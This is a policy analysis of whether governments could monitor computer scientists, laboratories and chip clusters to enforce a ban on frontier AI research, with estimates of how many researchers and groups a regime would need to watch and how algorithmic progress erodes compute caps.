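# Monitoring Computer Scientists for Dangerous AI Development: Feasibility and Scale

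## Why anyone would monitor AI researchers, and what that involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains them, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Some researchers believe that further progress in frontier AI could end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and a few have drafted rules to halt that progress. The rules start with computer chips, but some would also forbid certain kinds of research. To enforce such a ban, a government would need to know what computer scientists at home and abroad are working on. A monitoring regime is the set of laws, institutions and techniques it would use to find out.

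Since at least 2010, people have disagreed about whether such a regime could work. Much of the recent case that it could comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose staff advocate a halt. Their estimates warrant the same caution as any advocate's, though the staff are often frank about the weak spots.

### Chips, data and algorithms

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts using data until the network performs well. Developers can improve these systems with more computation, better data, or better methods.

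Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of hardware is measured in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert clusters into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts that capacity at 989 trillion FLOP per second, and the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 running at full speed would take about 128 years to do that much computation. Ten thousand would take under a week at full speed, but somewhat longer in practice because real clusters run below their rated speed.

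Proposals to restrain AI start with hardware because a handful of factories make nearly all the high-end chips, and a cluster of ten thousand of them is hard to hide.

Algorithmic progress makes monitoring chips less effective over time, because better methods get more capability from the same computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, and the authorities leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, as Scher and colleagues suggest. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, it reaches 16 chips after ln(10,000/16) / ln r years, which is a little under six years at the threefold rate and about nineteen months at the sixtyfold rate. Both figures assume steady progress, but progress can come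 in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

A cap on chips might slow the research too, since researchers need chips for experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations in pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) that went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers the hardware and computation each required. A cap of 8 H100s, worth roughly a quarter of a million dollars at 2025 prices, would have ruled out only about half of them. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight older chips, and all the training in their paper took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

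Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm an idea at scale, and anything closed companies don't disclose, so the true totals were higher. However, researchers under a cap would learn to economise. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The limits of small experiments partly offset this problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. Someone with eight chips may therefore find many promising ideas without learning which ones work at scale, and the larger tests needed to find out are easier to detect.

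Still, the MIRI authors conclude that a lasting halt would have to include restrictions on research itself. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues call them "normally a bad idea" but necessary. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that hardware controls would not stop progress, but it also reports that attempts to monitor or shape algorithmic research are not widespread, largely because of political and practical obstacles.

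### What a regime could watch

Scher uses "restricted research" to mean research that an agreement prohibits, either because it advances dangerous AI or because it would undermine the monitoring. Better ways to train general-purpose systems are an obvious example of the first. Methods for spreading one training run over many scattered clusters are an example of the second, because they weaken any control that depends on finding large clusters. "Controlled research" is closely related to restricted research and remains legal, but inspectors monitor it. The 2025 draft agreement uses "restricted" for both restricted and controlled research, which can confuse anyone who reads the two papers together. "Verification" means the methods by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping agreed rules. Scher extends the term to some measures that only prevent violations, on the ground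 that these also raise confidence.

A regime could watch people, organisations, publications or machines.

One reason to monitor AI researchers is that they have the skills needed to develop dangerous AI. Barnett describes a system that tracks researchers and interviews them regularly about their work, and notes that it would work less well if they moved to countries that refuse to cooperate.

Monitors can inspect more at an organisation than they can with an individual researcher, including its payroll, premises, code and meeting notes, provided the organisation has come forward. A declared organisation is one that the monitors know about and that has accepted inspection.

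Publications are probably the cheapest thing to monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects open scientific literature as part of its checks on civil nuclear sites, and Scher thinks the same practice would work for AI research. It would catch people who kept publishing in defiance of a ban, but not those who were discreet. A ban that stopped people from publishing would also cut off the supply of papers that the method depends on.

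Computers are the one input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Researchers use them to test ideas in small experiments and then to exploit those ideas in large runs. The large runs need clusters that a monitoring regime could plausibly locate, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of around eight H100s.

### Three kinds of violator

How much any of this helps depends on who is breaking the rules. Scher has three kinds of actor in mind.

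One is a state running a covert project, meaning research whose existence it hides from the monitors. The project would have money, excellent security and perhaps a secret data centre; Scher compares it to the Manhattan Project. Inspectors cannot demand records from a laboratory they have never heard of, so they must rely on whistleblowers and intelligence services to find it. Barnett points out that a government may refuse to open its classified programmes to foreign inspectors even if none of them is an AI project, and its rivals will still want proof.

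Established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are easy to find, and Scher expects them to be generally law-abiding. But they employ many of the people best able to do restricted research, and under a ban they could keep serving their existing models with much the same staff and equipment. Monitors would have to recognise a forbidden training method inside a large body of legitimate code, preferably without taking the company's trade secrets with them.

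Academics and small groups with few resources may act out of conviction. If they make progress, Scher expects it to come slowly, through the contributions of many individuals, or from the discovery of a new paradigm. An experiment on a few chips looks much like the work of any law-abiding laboratory, so monitors have to find a few violators among many legitimate researchers. When violators make up a very small share of the people monitored (a low base rate), even a careful method can flag mostly innocent people (false positives).

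A ban would shrink all three groups by deterrence, though nobody knows by how much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Why a research ban?*, from the book's online supplement, they guess that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. The first guess counts people and the second counts effort, and neither rests on data. The policing required would be very different if 0.1 percent remained than if 10 percent did.

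### The claim that control is infeasible

Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, wanted humanity to give up the technologies that lead to human-level AI, and wanted scientists to swear a kind of Hippocratic oath to do so. The law professor John McGinnis, responding to Joy in *Accelerating AI* (2010), thought this was hopeless.

McGinnis argued that a treaty on AI would be harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons, which he already considered beyond the power of international institutions. A bomb requires relatively few technologies but a lot of infrastructure. There are many possible routes to human-level AI, and more will probably turn up. "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage", or at least by institutions no richer than colleges. He also argued that states want the military advantage, and that if the United States held back, rogue nations would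 have more reason to continue. Industry pays well for advances. Many scientists would refuse the oath because they do not share Joy's fears, and many governments would not let the others honour it. Even willing scientists would struggle to comply, because it is hard to predict which discoveries will advance AI. McGinnis concluded that verifying a global treaty was not feasible, and that a state would find it difficult to enforce a ban even on its own residents, "at least at current levels of technology".

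That last qualification was wise. The premise that AI could be developed in a garage now looks half right. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, far more than a garage could hold, but many of the ideas behind such models came from experiments on a few chips. The premise that there are many routes to AI has mattered less while one approach, deep learning on specialised chips, has produced the frontier systems. It could soon matter again, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not survive a successful paradigm that needed far less computation. The oath is a poor guide to how people would respond to criminal law. McGinnis still seems correct about the difficulty of prediction, which Scher also lists as an obstacle to screening research plans in advance. Good verification can reassure a government that rival states are complying, but it cannot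 make that government want to comply.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, took a more divided view. Their survey covers proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, and it treats regulation and prohibition separately. The regulatory proposals include review boards modeled on those that oversee medical research at universities, with powers ranging from supervising a project to banning it. They worried about enforcement because a single uncooperative nation might undo the whole effort, no clear line divides AGI from narrower AI, and developers who find the rules silly may follow only the letter of them. Mass surveillance would be ethically problematic and would face heavy political resistance.

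However, they were less pessimistic about secrecy than McGinnis, whom they cite. They wrote that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might plausibly detect. They were "generally supportive of regulation", partly because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not know which form of regulation would work best.

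They dismissed prohibition as not viable because it shares the problems of regulation to a greater degree. They also found no precedent for permanently abandoning a general, multi-use technology, and saw no theoretical reason to expect success. Sotala was then at MIRI, which now drafts such prohibitions. The 2025 draft does not flatly contradict the earlier position, because it proposes a halt until development is safe and would leave existing systems and narrow applications alone. But the halt might last decades, which is close enough to permanent that the lack of precedent still counts against it.

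McGinnis did not discuss how many people can do frontier AI research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to it, and Scher infers that a regime would need to watch only a limited number of people. Barnett sees another advantage: a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. That would help against covert state projects, where help is most lacking. It would help much less against a new paradigm, whose inventor may not be on any list, and the whole argument no longer holds if AI systems take over the research.

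### Coverage, detection and cost

Anyone who says that monitoring would work, or that it could not, owes an answer on three points.

Coverage is the share of the people, organisations and machines capable of restricted research that the monitors watch. Detection concerns what the monitors notice among those they watch, and how many false positives they accept to notice it. Because the two multiply, a regime that watched 90 percent of capable groups and noticed half of the violations among them would catch 45 percent of all violations, if violators were no more common among the unwatched. They probably would be more common there, since covert projects try to avoid being watched.

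Monitoring AI researchers would take money, restrict liberty and prevent some scientific work. Scher warns that governments could use some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues expect that the restrictions may have to be somewhat broad within AI, and they accept that an authoritarian government could misuse the tracking of researchers. They reply that superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people would concentrate power far more. That argument is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts it has less reason to accept interviews, monitored laptops and papers held for clearance, which would mostly affect people who have broken no rule.

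## How many people could build advanced AI

The size of a monitoring regime depends on who counts as an AI researcher, and estimates range from about 150 people to tens of millions. Scher and colleagues cover most of that range in their draft agreement, which lists a series of increasingly large groups. The groups are only roughly nested, since a chip engineer at Samsung may never have attended an AI conference. Each figure is based on a different kind of evidence.

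### The people who lead training runs

The smallest estimate comes from David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab in 2025. In an interview with The Verge that August, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, he said he would trust "probably sub-150" people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to train a frontier model. He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of the 150, and that the whole market was fewer than 1,000 people.

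Luan attributes the scarcity to the difficulty of dividing the work. In ordinary software, one engineer can build the save feature while another handles cloud storage. A frontier model is a single product, and a choice in pre-training can interfere unpredictably with choices in later stages. Adding people therefore helps less than usual, and he would rather have ten of the best than a hundred average ones. If he is right, the number of experienced leaders stays small partly because each large training run has room for only a few.

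Luan's count is one executive's impression. He gave no list, and he can only vouch for people whose work he knows, so he probably undercounts researchers at Chinese companies. He was also hiring, and he used the scarcity to explain why very high pay was rational. The number of such people still matters to a monitoring regime because, on his account, a covert project to train a frontier model would need at least a few of them.

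### The staff of the leading companies

Scher and colleagues base their next figure, about 5,000 technical staff, on the credits that companies publish with their models. They counted 2,708 contributors: 1,135 to Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 to Meta's Llama 3, 470 to OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 to DeepSeek-V3, 177 to Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 to Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to count, and other companies may also have capable staff, so the researchers raise their estimate to "on the order of 5,000", of which nearly half, about 2,300 people, is not based on a count.

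Some of the people credited do not do research. Companies choose whom to credit and can include people who prepared data, ran servers or tested the finished model. Google credited nearly seven times as many people as Moonshot AI, which probably reflects the size and habits of the two companies more than the number of researchers a frontier model needs. A monitoring regime might still want to know about some of the non-researchers. An engineer who can keep thousands of chips running through a long training run would be useful to a covert project even if she had never worked on algorithms.

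Staff turnover causes a different problem, because the credits record jobs, while a monitoring regime would need to track people. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* reports that Wu Yonghui, a former Google vice president who helped develop Gemini, now heads research for ByteDance's AI arm, and that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Neither ByteDance nor Tencent is among the six companies in the count. Someone who moves between two of the six may be counted twice, which inflates the total. Someone who leaves the industry drops out of later credits but keeps what they learned. If, purely for illustration, 15 percent of the 5,000 left each year and were replaced, after three years there would be about 2,250 former staff to track in addition to the current 5,000.

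The credits, which date from 2024 and 2025, are also getting old. Luan expected the field to expand, but growth has been uneven. Meta, for example, said in April 2026 that it would lay off 10 percent of its staff. If only half of the estimated 5,000 people do relevant research and the companies have not grown, the figure falls to 2,500. If all of them do and staffs have doubled, it rises to 10,000. The estimate is therefore reasonable as an order of magnitude, but too imprecise for a government to use in setting a budget.

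### Researchers at consultancies

Many people with the right skills work for firms that never release a model. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for such people at IT consultancies, hoping to recruit them for AI safety work. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered services in machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data). These firms employed about 3.27 million people, most of them at a few very large companies.

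To estimate how many of those employees were researchers, the team collected 585 CVs from LinkedIn, and two people independently judged whether each showed technical research talent. The team tested keyword filters and language models against those judgements and ran the best of them on consultancy staff. It then combined the results in a statistical model to estimate the number of researchers at each firm. The median estimate across all firms was 1,121 research staff, with an 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165. About four-fifths of the total worked at 81 firms, and the method detected no researchers at 126 firms.

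The wide interval is justified. On the test CVs, the final method recognised 79 percent of the people the reviewers had judged qualified and correctly rejected 92.6 percent of the others. But on the median estimate, only about one consultancy employee in 2,900 is a researcher. Applying the method to each of the 3.27 million employees without correction would wrongly flag about 242,000 people and correctly flag fewer than 900. The statistical model corrects for this with assumptions about how rare researchers are, so the total partly depends on those assumptions. For Anthropic, which had about 2,000 employees, the team's estimate was nine research staff. The team attributes that result to assumptions tuned for consultancies and to a lack of full CV readings for the company.

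The search has other gaps that would matter more to a monitoring regime than to a recruiter. It was in English and relied on LinkedIn and a business database, so it probably missed firms outside the West. The team also removed 636 organisations for having about ten employees or fewer, but very small groups are among the hardest for a government to track.

Because a CV is weak evidence of ability, the team also set a three-day practical test, which eight organisations took. They had to extend an existing research codebase with a method for making a model forget selected data. Five earned at least a conditional recommendation, and three of those scored above 90 percent, so some people outside the well-known laboratories can do difficult work quickly. However, even the highly competent firms preferred an outside senior researcher to set the direction, which fits Luan's view that leaders are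 scarcer than capable staff.

If the median is about right, the consultancies employ roughly a fifth as many researchers as the leading AI companies. A monitoring regime that built its register from those companies' payrolls would miss all of the consultancies' researchers.

### Authors and conference-goers

Scher and colleagues do not say how they arrived at their figure of 70,000 attendees at top AI conferences. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts attendance at the major conferences at about 101,000 in 2025. The lower figure may come from an earlier year or cover fewer conferences. The previous edition's data, republished in Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025), ended in 2024 and covered thirteen conferences.

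Neither figure is a headcount. Stanford HAI's total adds up attendance at each event, so a person who went to three conferences counts three times. It includes online viewers, who are hard for organisers to count, and about 15,000 visits to two robotics conferences. If the average attendee went to one and a half events, which is a guess, the 101,000 visits would represent about 67,000 people. Some of them would be students, recruiters or salespeople.

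Counting authors is better because an author has at least contributed to research. Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of Carnegie China studied 10,280 authors of papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, that was about 40 percent of the total, which implies roughly 25,700 authors.

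Many of those 25,700 people work on subjects that no proposed ban would cover. The total also leaves out people whose papers NeurIPS rejected, and in 2019 it accepted only about one in five. More seriously, the total can miss people at companies that don't publish their best work. Stanford HAI finds that industry produced 19 of the year's hundred most-cited AI papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, while its share of notable new models kept growing. Some of the people closest to the frontier are therefore becoming less visible in the literature, and a monitoring regime could find them only through their employers.

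### Chip engineers and casual users

Scher and colleagues arrive at their figure of about a million hardware employees by adding up the staff of ten companies, which comes to 896,000. These include the chip designer Nvidia (36,000), the chip manufacturer TSMC (84,000) and ASML (44,000), which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. More than half of the total work for Samsung or Huawei, which also make phones and many other products. In the same draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. They also propose monitoring the companies instead of the individuals, since a few rogue engineers could hardly build an advanced chip factory on their own. That seems sensible, and it would avoid having to monitor nearly a million people individually.

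The widest group is people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that it numbers in the millions or tens of millions. They base this on the 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in April 2025, the roughly 4.8 million students who had taken Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course, and an estimated 47 million professional software developers worldwide. An account or a course enrolment is weak evidence that someone could advance frontier AI. Stanford HAI counts 5.58 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, but only about 207,000 of them, fewer than 4 percent, had at least ten endorsements from other users.

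### Where the researchers are

Ma and Yang found that 41 percent of the NeurIPS authors in their sample worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022 the shares were 27 and 46 percent. If the sample is representative, an agreement between the two governments would cover about three-quarters of these researchers and leave out roughly 6,400.

China's share depends on what one counts. Its three companies account for 544 of the 2,708 people in the model credits, or 20 percent. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8 percent of AI publications in 2024 to China and 7.3 percent to the United States, but it could not identify a country for 39 percent of them. Leaving those out raises China's share to about 29 percent. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts it at nearly 36 percent in 2025, but it defines an AI paper differently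 and uses data in which only about half of the papers have a known affiliation. Monitors who used publications to locate research would also lack this information for many papers.

Estimates for China vary even more, depending on who is counted. The credits list 544 people, while NeurIPS authors number about 10,500 if the 41 percent share holds for all of them. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reports 52,000 AI researchers in 2024, nearly a hundred times the number credited, including 3,453 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The counts also differ within a single company. Zhang's source counts 633 researchers at Alibaba, which credited 177 people on Qwen3. It counts 992 at Tencent, which is more than 40 percent of the allowance Scher and colleagues made for all the companies missing from their list. City AM's *China overtakes UK in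 AI talent race* cites a claim by the research-data company Digital Science that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Among NeurIPS authors, however, China leads the United States alone by only seven percentage points.

Most researchers do not move often. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 while working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. At that rate, a little over 2 percent leave each year, which is slow enough to keep a register of names and employers current. People also tend to work in the country where they trained. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024)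 reports that 80 percent of AI researchers who attended graduate school in the United States stayed there, as did 90 percent of those who attended graduate school in China.

Senior researchers may now be moving from the United States to China faster. InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026) reports that recruiters counted more than thirty high-level researchers who made the move within twelve months, up from fewer than ten the year before. Thirty people would be about 0.1 percent of the 25,700 authors, but more than 3 percent of Luan's group of fewer than 1,000 if they all belonged to it. Recruiters have an interest in making the movement look large, and Luan's group has no membership list, so no one can check how many of these researchers belong to it.

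Migration in the other direction is harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports thirty Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every one person who made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* words the ratio slightly differently, and neither article makes clear whether that one person is an American in China or anyone who moved there. IANS adds that many people in the data chose their country years ago, so the data may not yet reflect recent American visa restrictions. According to newer figures in Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of Stanford HAI's report, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in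 the last year alone.

Researchers are easier to track when fewer of them move between the United States and China, but each country also learns less about the other's researchers. Of the Chinese-educated researchers in Ma and Yang's sample, 69 percent worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022, and both governments have put up further barriers, including Chinese limits on leaving the country. Li Yaqi, a researcher in Singapore, said in the broadcaster CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that the old circulation of students and engineers "kept each side legible to the other". An American official can ask people in California which of their former colleagues in Beijing are good researchers, but this will be less useful when the researchers in Beijing have never left China.

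### Who a regime would have to cover

Monitoring only the few hundred people in Luan's estimate would be cheap, and it would be enough if nobody else could do the work. Some evidence supports the view that nobody else could. Many ideas fail at scale, the parts of a large training run interfere with each other, and even the able consultancies wanted someone senior to guide them.

But Luan was describing people fit to run a very expensive project, and restricted research includes much cheaper work, such as the eight-chip experiments in Barnett's study. A capable academic who has never led a large training run might find a better training method through experiments that small. In Stanford HAI's data, academia produced 68 percent of the 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation, and industry produced 11.5 percent. Most of these papers have no bearing on frontier AI, but the few that do could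 come from almost anywhere in the field.

The contributor lists also suggest how small a capable team can be. Moonshot AI credited 168 people on Kimi K2. The table below shows what share of each group a covert project of that size would employ if it hired only from that group.

| Group | Estimated size | Source | 168 people as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luan's leaders and other highly valuable contributors | under 1,000 | *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* | at least 17% |
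| Technical staff of leading companies | about 5,000 | Scher and colleagues | 3.4% |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors | about 25,700 | InfoCom | 0.7% |
| Attendees of top conferences | about 70,000 | Scher and colleagues | 0.2% |
| Employees of hardware companies | about 900,000 | Scher and colleagues | 0.02% |
| People with basic technical knowledge, taking 10 million | millions to tens of millions | Scher and colleagues | 0.002% |

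Barnett's point about the difficulty of recruiting in secret therefore applies to the most experienced researchers, but nobody would notice 168 people missing from 10 million. A covert project would presumably draw on several groups, with a few experienced leaders and many capable people who are little known in the field. Monitors would be most likely to spot the leaders, and Luan's account suggests that the others would struggle without them.

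That is a reason to monitor some people more closely than others. The 5,000 or so company staff, plus those who left recently, are few enough for a government to know by name and talk to regularly. Lighter measures could cover the wider group of authors, such as a register of employers and an explanation of what the law forbids. If the ban is narrow, the author counts are consistent with Scher's overall estimate of tens of thousands. Monitoring the millions beyond that by name would cost a great deal and find almost nothing.

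Any list of people who could build advanced AI would go out of date. Luan says that some of the best people in the field started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics, quantitative finance or undergraduate research can make a large difference very quickly. Physicists and financial analysts far outnumber the AI researchers on any such list. Within five years, a list drawn up at the start of a ban might miss a good share of the capable people.

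However, Luan says newcomers learn fast only when they work beside people who already know the lessons of earlier training runs. People pick up much of that knowledge by doing the work and seldom write it down. A ban would close most of the places where newcomers could learn it, because the frontier laboratories would stop doing large training runs. Over a halt of ten or twenty years, the people with direct experience would age and change careers, and their knowledge would gradually stop matching the available hardware. Retraining is therefore a bigger worry in the first few years, while many recent practitioners are still around to teach newcomers, or inside a state project that has recruited some of them.

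Tacit skill is less of a barrier when training methods change. Luan argues that every new method gives outsiders an opportunity because the incumbents' experience with the old one starts to hold them back. He thinks DeepSeek caught up by going straight to models that reason step by step.

The draft agreement would also let the wider pool keep growing. Because it does not restrict narrow applications, universities would still teach machine learning and their graduates would still learn to train models, though smaller ones. By Zhang's figures, the number of AI researchers in China rose more than fivefold in nine years, or about 20 percent a year. Even at half that rate, the number of researchers would double in a little over seven years, while the number of people who had led a frontier training run would slowly fall.

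## How many laboratories and computer clusters would need watching

Most people who develop advanced AI work for organisations and run their experiments on clusters of chips, so a government that lost track of some researchers might still be able to monitor the places where they work. It would first have to decide which places to count, because the number of AI developers ranges from a handful of companies to several dozen projects, depending on the definition. Far more groups than that have a computer cluster good enough for useful research.

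### Projects that aim at AGI

Before language models became a large industry, the obvious way to find risky AI projects was to ask who was trying to build AGI. Baum (2017) did this for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, and called it the first survey of its kind. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, for which the usually quoted count is 72 projects.

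The team worked from openly published information and found many projects that the 2017 survey had missed, so it treated its total as a lower bound. Nobody can use the two surveys to work out how fast the field was growing, because part of the increase came from better searching. Published statements are also an unreliable guide to motives. Most of the corporate projects did not mention profit as a goal, although it presumably was one for many of them. A ban would make published information even less reliable, because people who planned to break the ban would stop advertising an interest in AGI.

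Both surveys could include a project because it aimed at AGI, even if it lacked the staff or chips to get there, and could leave out a company that trained a very capable model for a narrower commercial purpose. They are now mainly of historical interest, but any register that relies on what organisations say about themselves would have the same weakness.

### Developers of large models

Another approach is to count the models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, though the total depends heavily on the threshold. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above 10²⁴ FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. Almost none had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold a hundred times higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the first model in its data to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

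The count at 10²⁶ FLOP should grow quickly as companies spend more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above the threshold by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, and the institute's newsletter gives about 30 for the start of 2027. "Notable" means state-of-the-art, highly cited or historically significant, so the projection leaves out less prominent models. But it counts models, and one developer can release several. If each developer had, say, five models above the threshold in 2030, 200 models would mean 40 developers.

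A high threshold also leaves out some of the developers that monitors would most want to know about. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of 10²⁶, yet Scher and colleagues count models trained with about that much computation as close to the 2025 frontier. As computation gets cheaper, more models pass a fixed threshold and the list grows. Better methods meanwhile let developers reach a given level of capability with less and less computation, so the threshold misses increasingly capable models.

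Even above the threshold, outsiders often have to guess how much computation a model used. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI looked for any model whose test scores matched those of the weakest models known to have passed that threshold, and it searched Chinese leaderboards separately. It then estimated the computation used to train each candidate, sometimes indirectly because the developer had disclosed too little. This method works for companies that release their models and want people to notice them, but a covert project would not submit its model to a leaderboard.

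The number of laboratories to watch also depends on the legal definition used. A law that applied only above a certain annual revenue would leave out universities, state laboratories and well-funded start-ups that have no product yet. A voluntary arrangement, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers only the companies that choose to sign. Lawmakers set such limits to spare small firms or avoid a fight with large ones, but a monitoring regime that used the same definitions would miss the organisations they exclude.

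### What small clusters have produced

None of these lists shows who could do restricted research, because a group can invent a better training method without training a large model or announcing an interest in AGI. The number of capable groups depends on how much hardware the work requires. The most direct evidence comes from Barnett, who studied 36 pre-training innovations and found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them.

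Barnett began with five models, the first three generations of Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's V2 and V3, because their developers published unusually detailed accounts of how they trained them. He included only techniques that the developers had used, leaving out others even if researchers often cited them. For each technique, he added up the computation used for every model trained in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough information.

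Testing an innovation can require fast hardware but little total computation. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory requirements among many chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s, but the tests used negligible computation because the inventors did not have to train a whole model. A quarter of the 36 innovations used negligible computation. Most of these produce mathematically the same result as an older method more efficiently, so a few steps of training are enough to test them.

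The finding that half of the innovations fit under the cap is somewhat uncertain, because the appendix gives hardware for only 23 of the 36. Thirteen of those 23, or 57 percent, used hardware equivalent to fewer than eight H100s. Of the 13 with no hardware figure, ten required more than 10²² FLOP each, which would take eight H100s about a month at half their rated 16-bit speed. Those ten were probably developed on larger clusters. If all of them were, at most 16 of the 36, or 44 percent, would have fitted under the cap.

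A cap on total computation gives a similar result, since 18 of the 36 innovations took no more than 10²¹ FLOP. But Barnett considers the two caps separately, and they rule out different innovations. Seven of the 18 under the computation cap ran on more than eight H100s, mostly because they were ways of spreading training over many chips. With both caps in force, inventors could have developed at most 11 of the 36 the way they did.

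Recent innovations have also taken more computation than older ones. All eight on the list from 2024 took at least 10²¹ FLOP, and seven took more than 6 × 10²², or about six months' work for eight H100s. Barnett estimates that the total per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took negligible computation. Hardware capacity has grown about 2.1-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would use around 1,000 H100s.

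That would help monitors considerably, because a cluster of 1,000 chips is much easier to find than one of eight. However, these figures record how many chips researchers used, and a company with 10,000 chips has little reason to test its ideas on eight. The trend is therefore better evidence of how many chips rich laboratories choose to use than of how few someone would need to make progress.

Of the 13 innovations known to have used fewer than eight H100s, companies produced eight and universities five. Nine came from the United States or China, two from Britain, and one each from Germany and Singapore. The sample is tiny and covers only techniques that Meta and DeepSeek adopted, but it suggests that an agreement between the United States and China would not cover a fair number of productive small groups.

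If eight chips are enough, the number of capable groups is probably in the thousands. Papers at NeurIPS in 2025 had roughly 25,700 authors. If they work in groups of ten, which is only a guess, there are about 2,600 groups, not counting researchers at consultancies. Many of these groups study subjects that no ban would cover, but a monitoring regime would still have to find out which ones.

### Whether an idea works at scale

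Far fewer groups would need watching if the important ideas only helped in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that this has often been the case.

Researchers can compare methods by how much computation they save. Suppose an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only C / f(C), so f(C) is the gain from the new method. If f is the same for every C, a university laboratory benefits as much from the new method as Google does. If f rises with C, large developers benefit more. This happens when a model's error falls faster with added computation under the new method. If the error is proportional to C⁻ᵃ under the old method and C⁻ᵇ under the new one, with b larger than a, the gain f(C) is proportional to C raised to the power 1 − a/b.

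Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods had made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time to measure how much computation each saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Including other papers' estimates for untested improvements raised the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than the earlier estimate.

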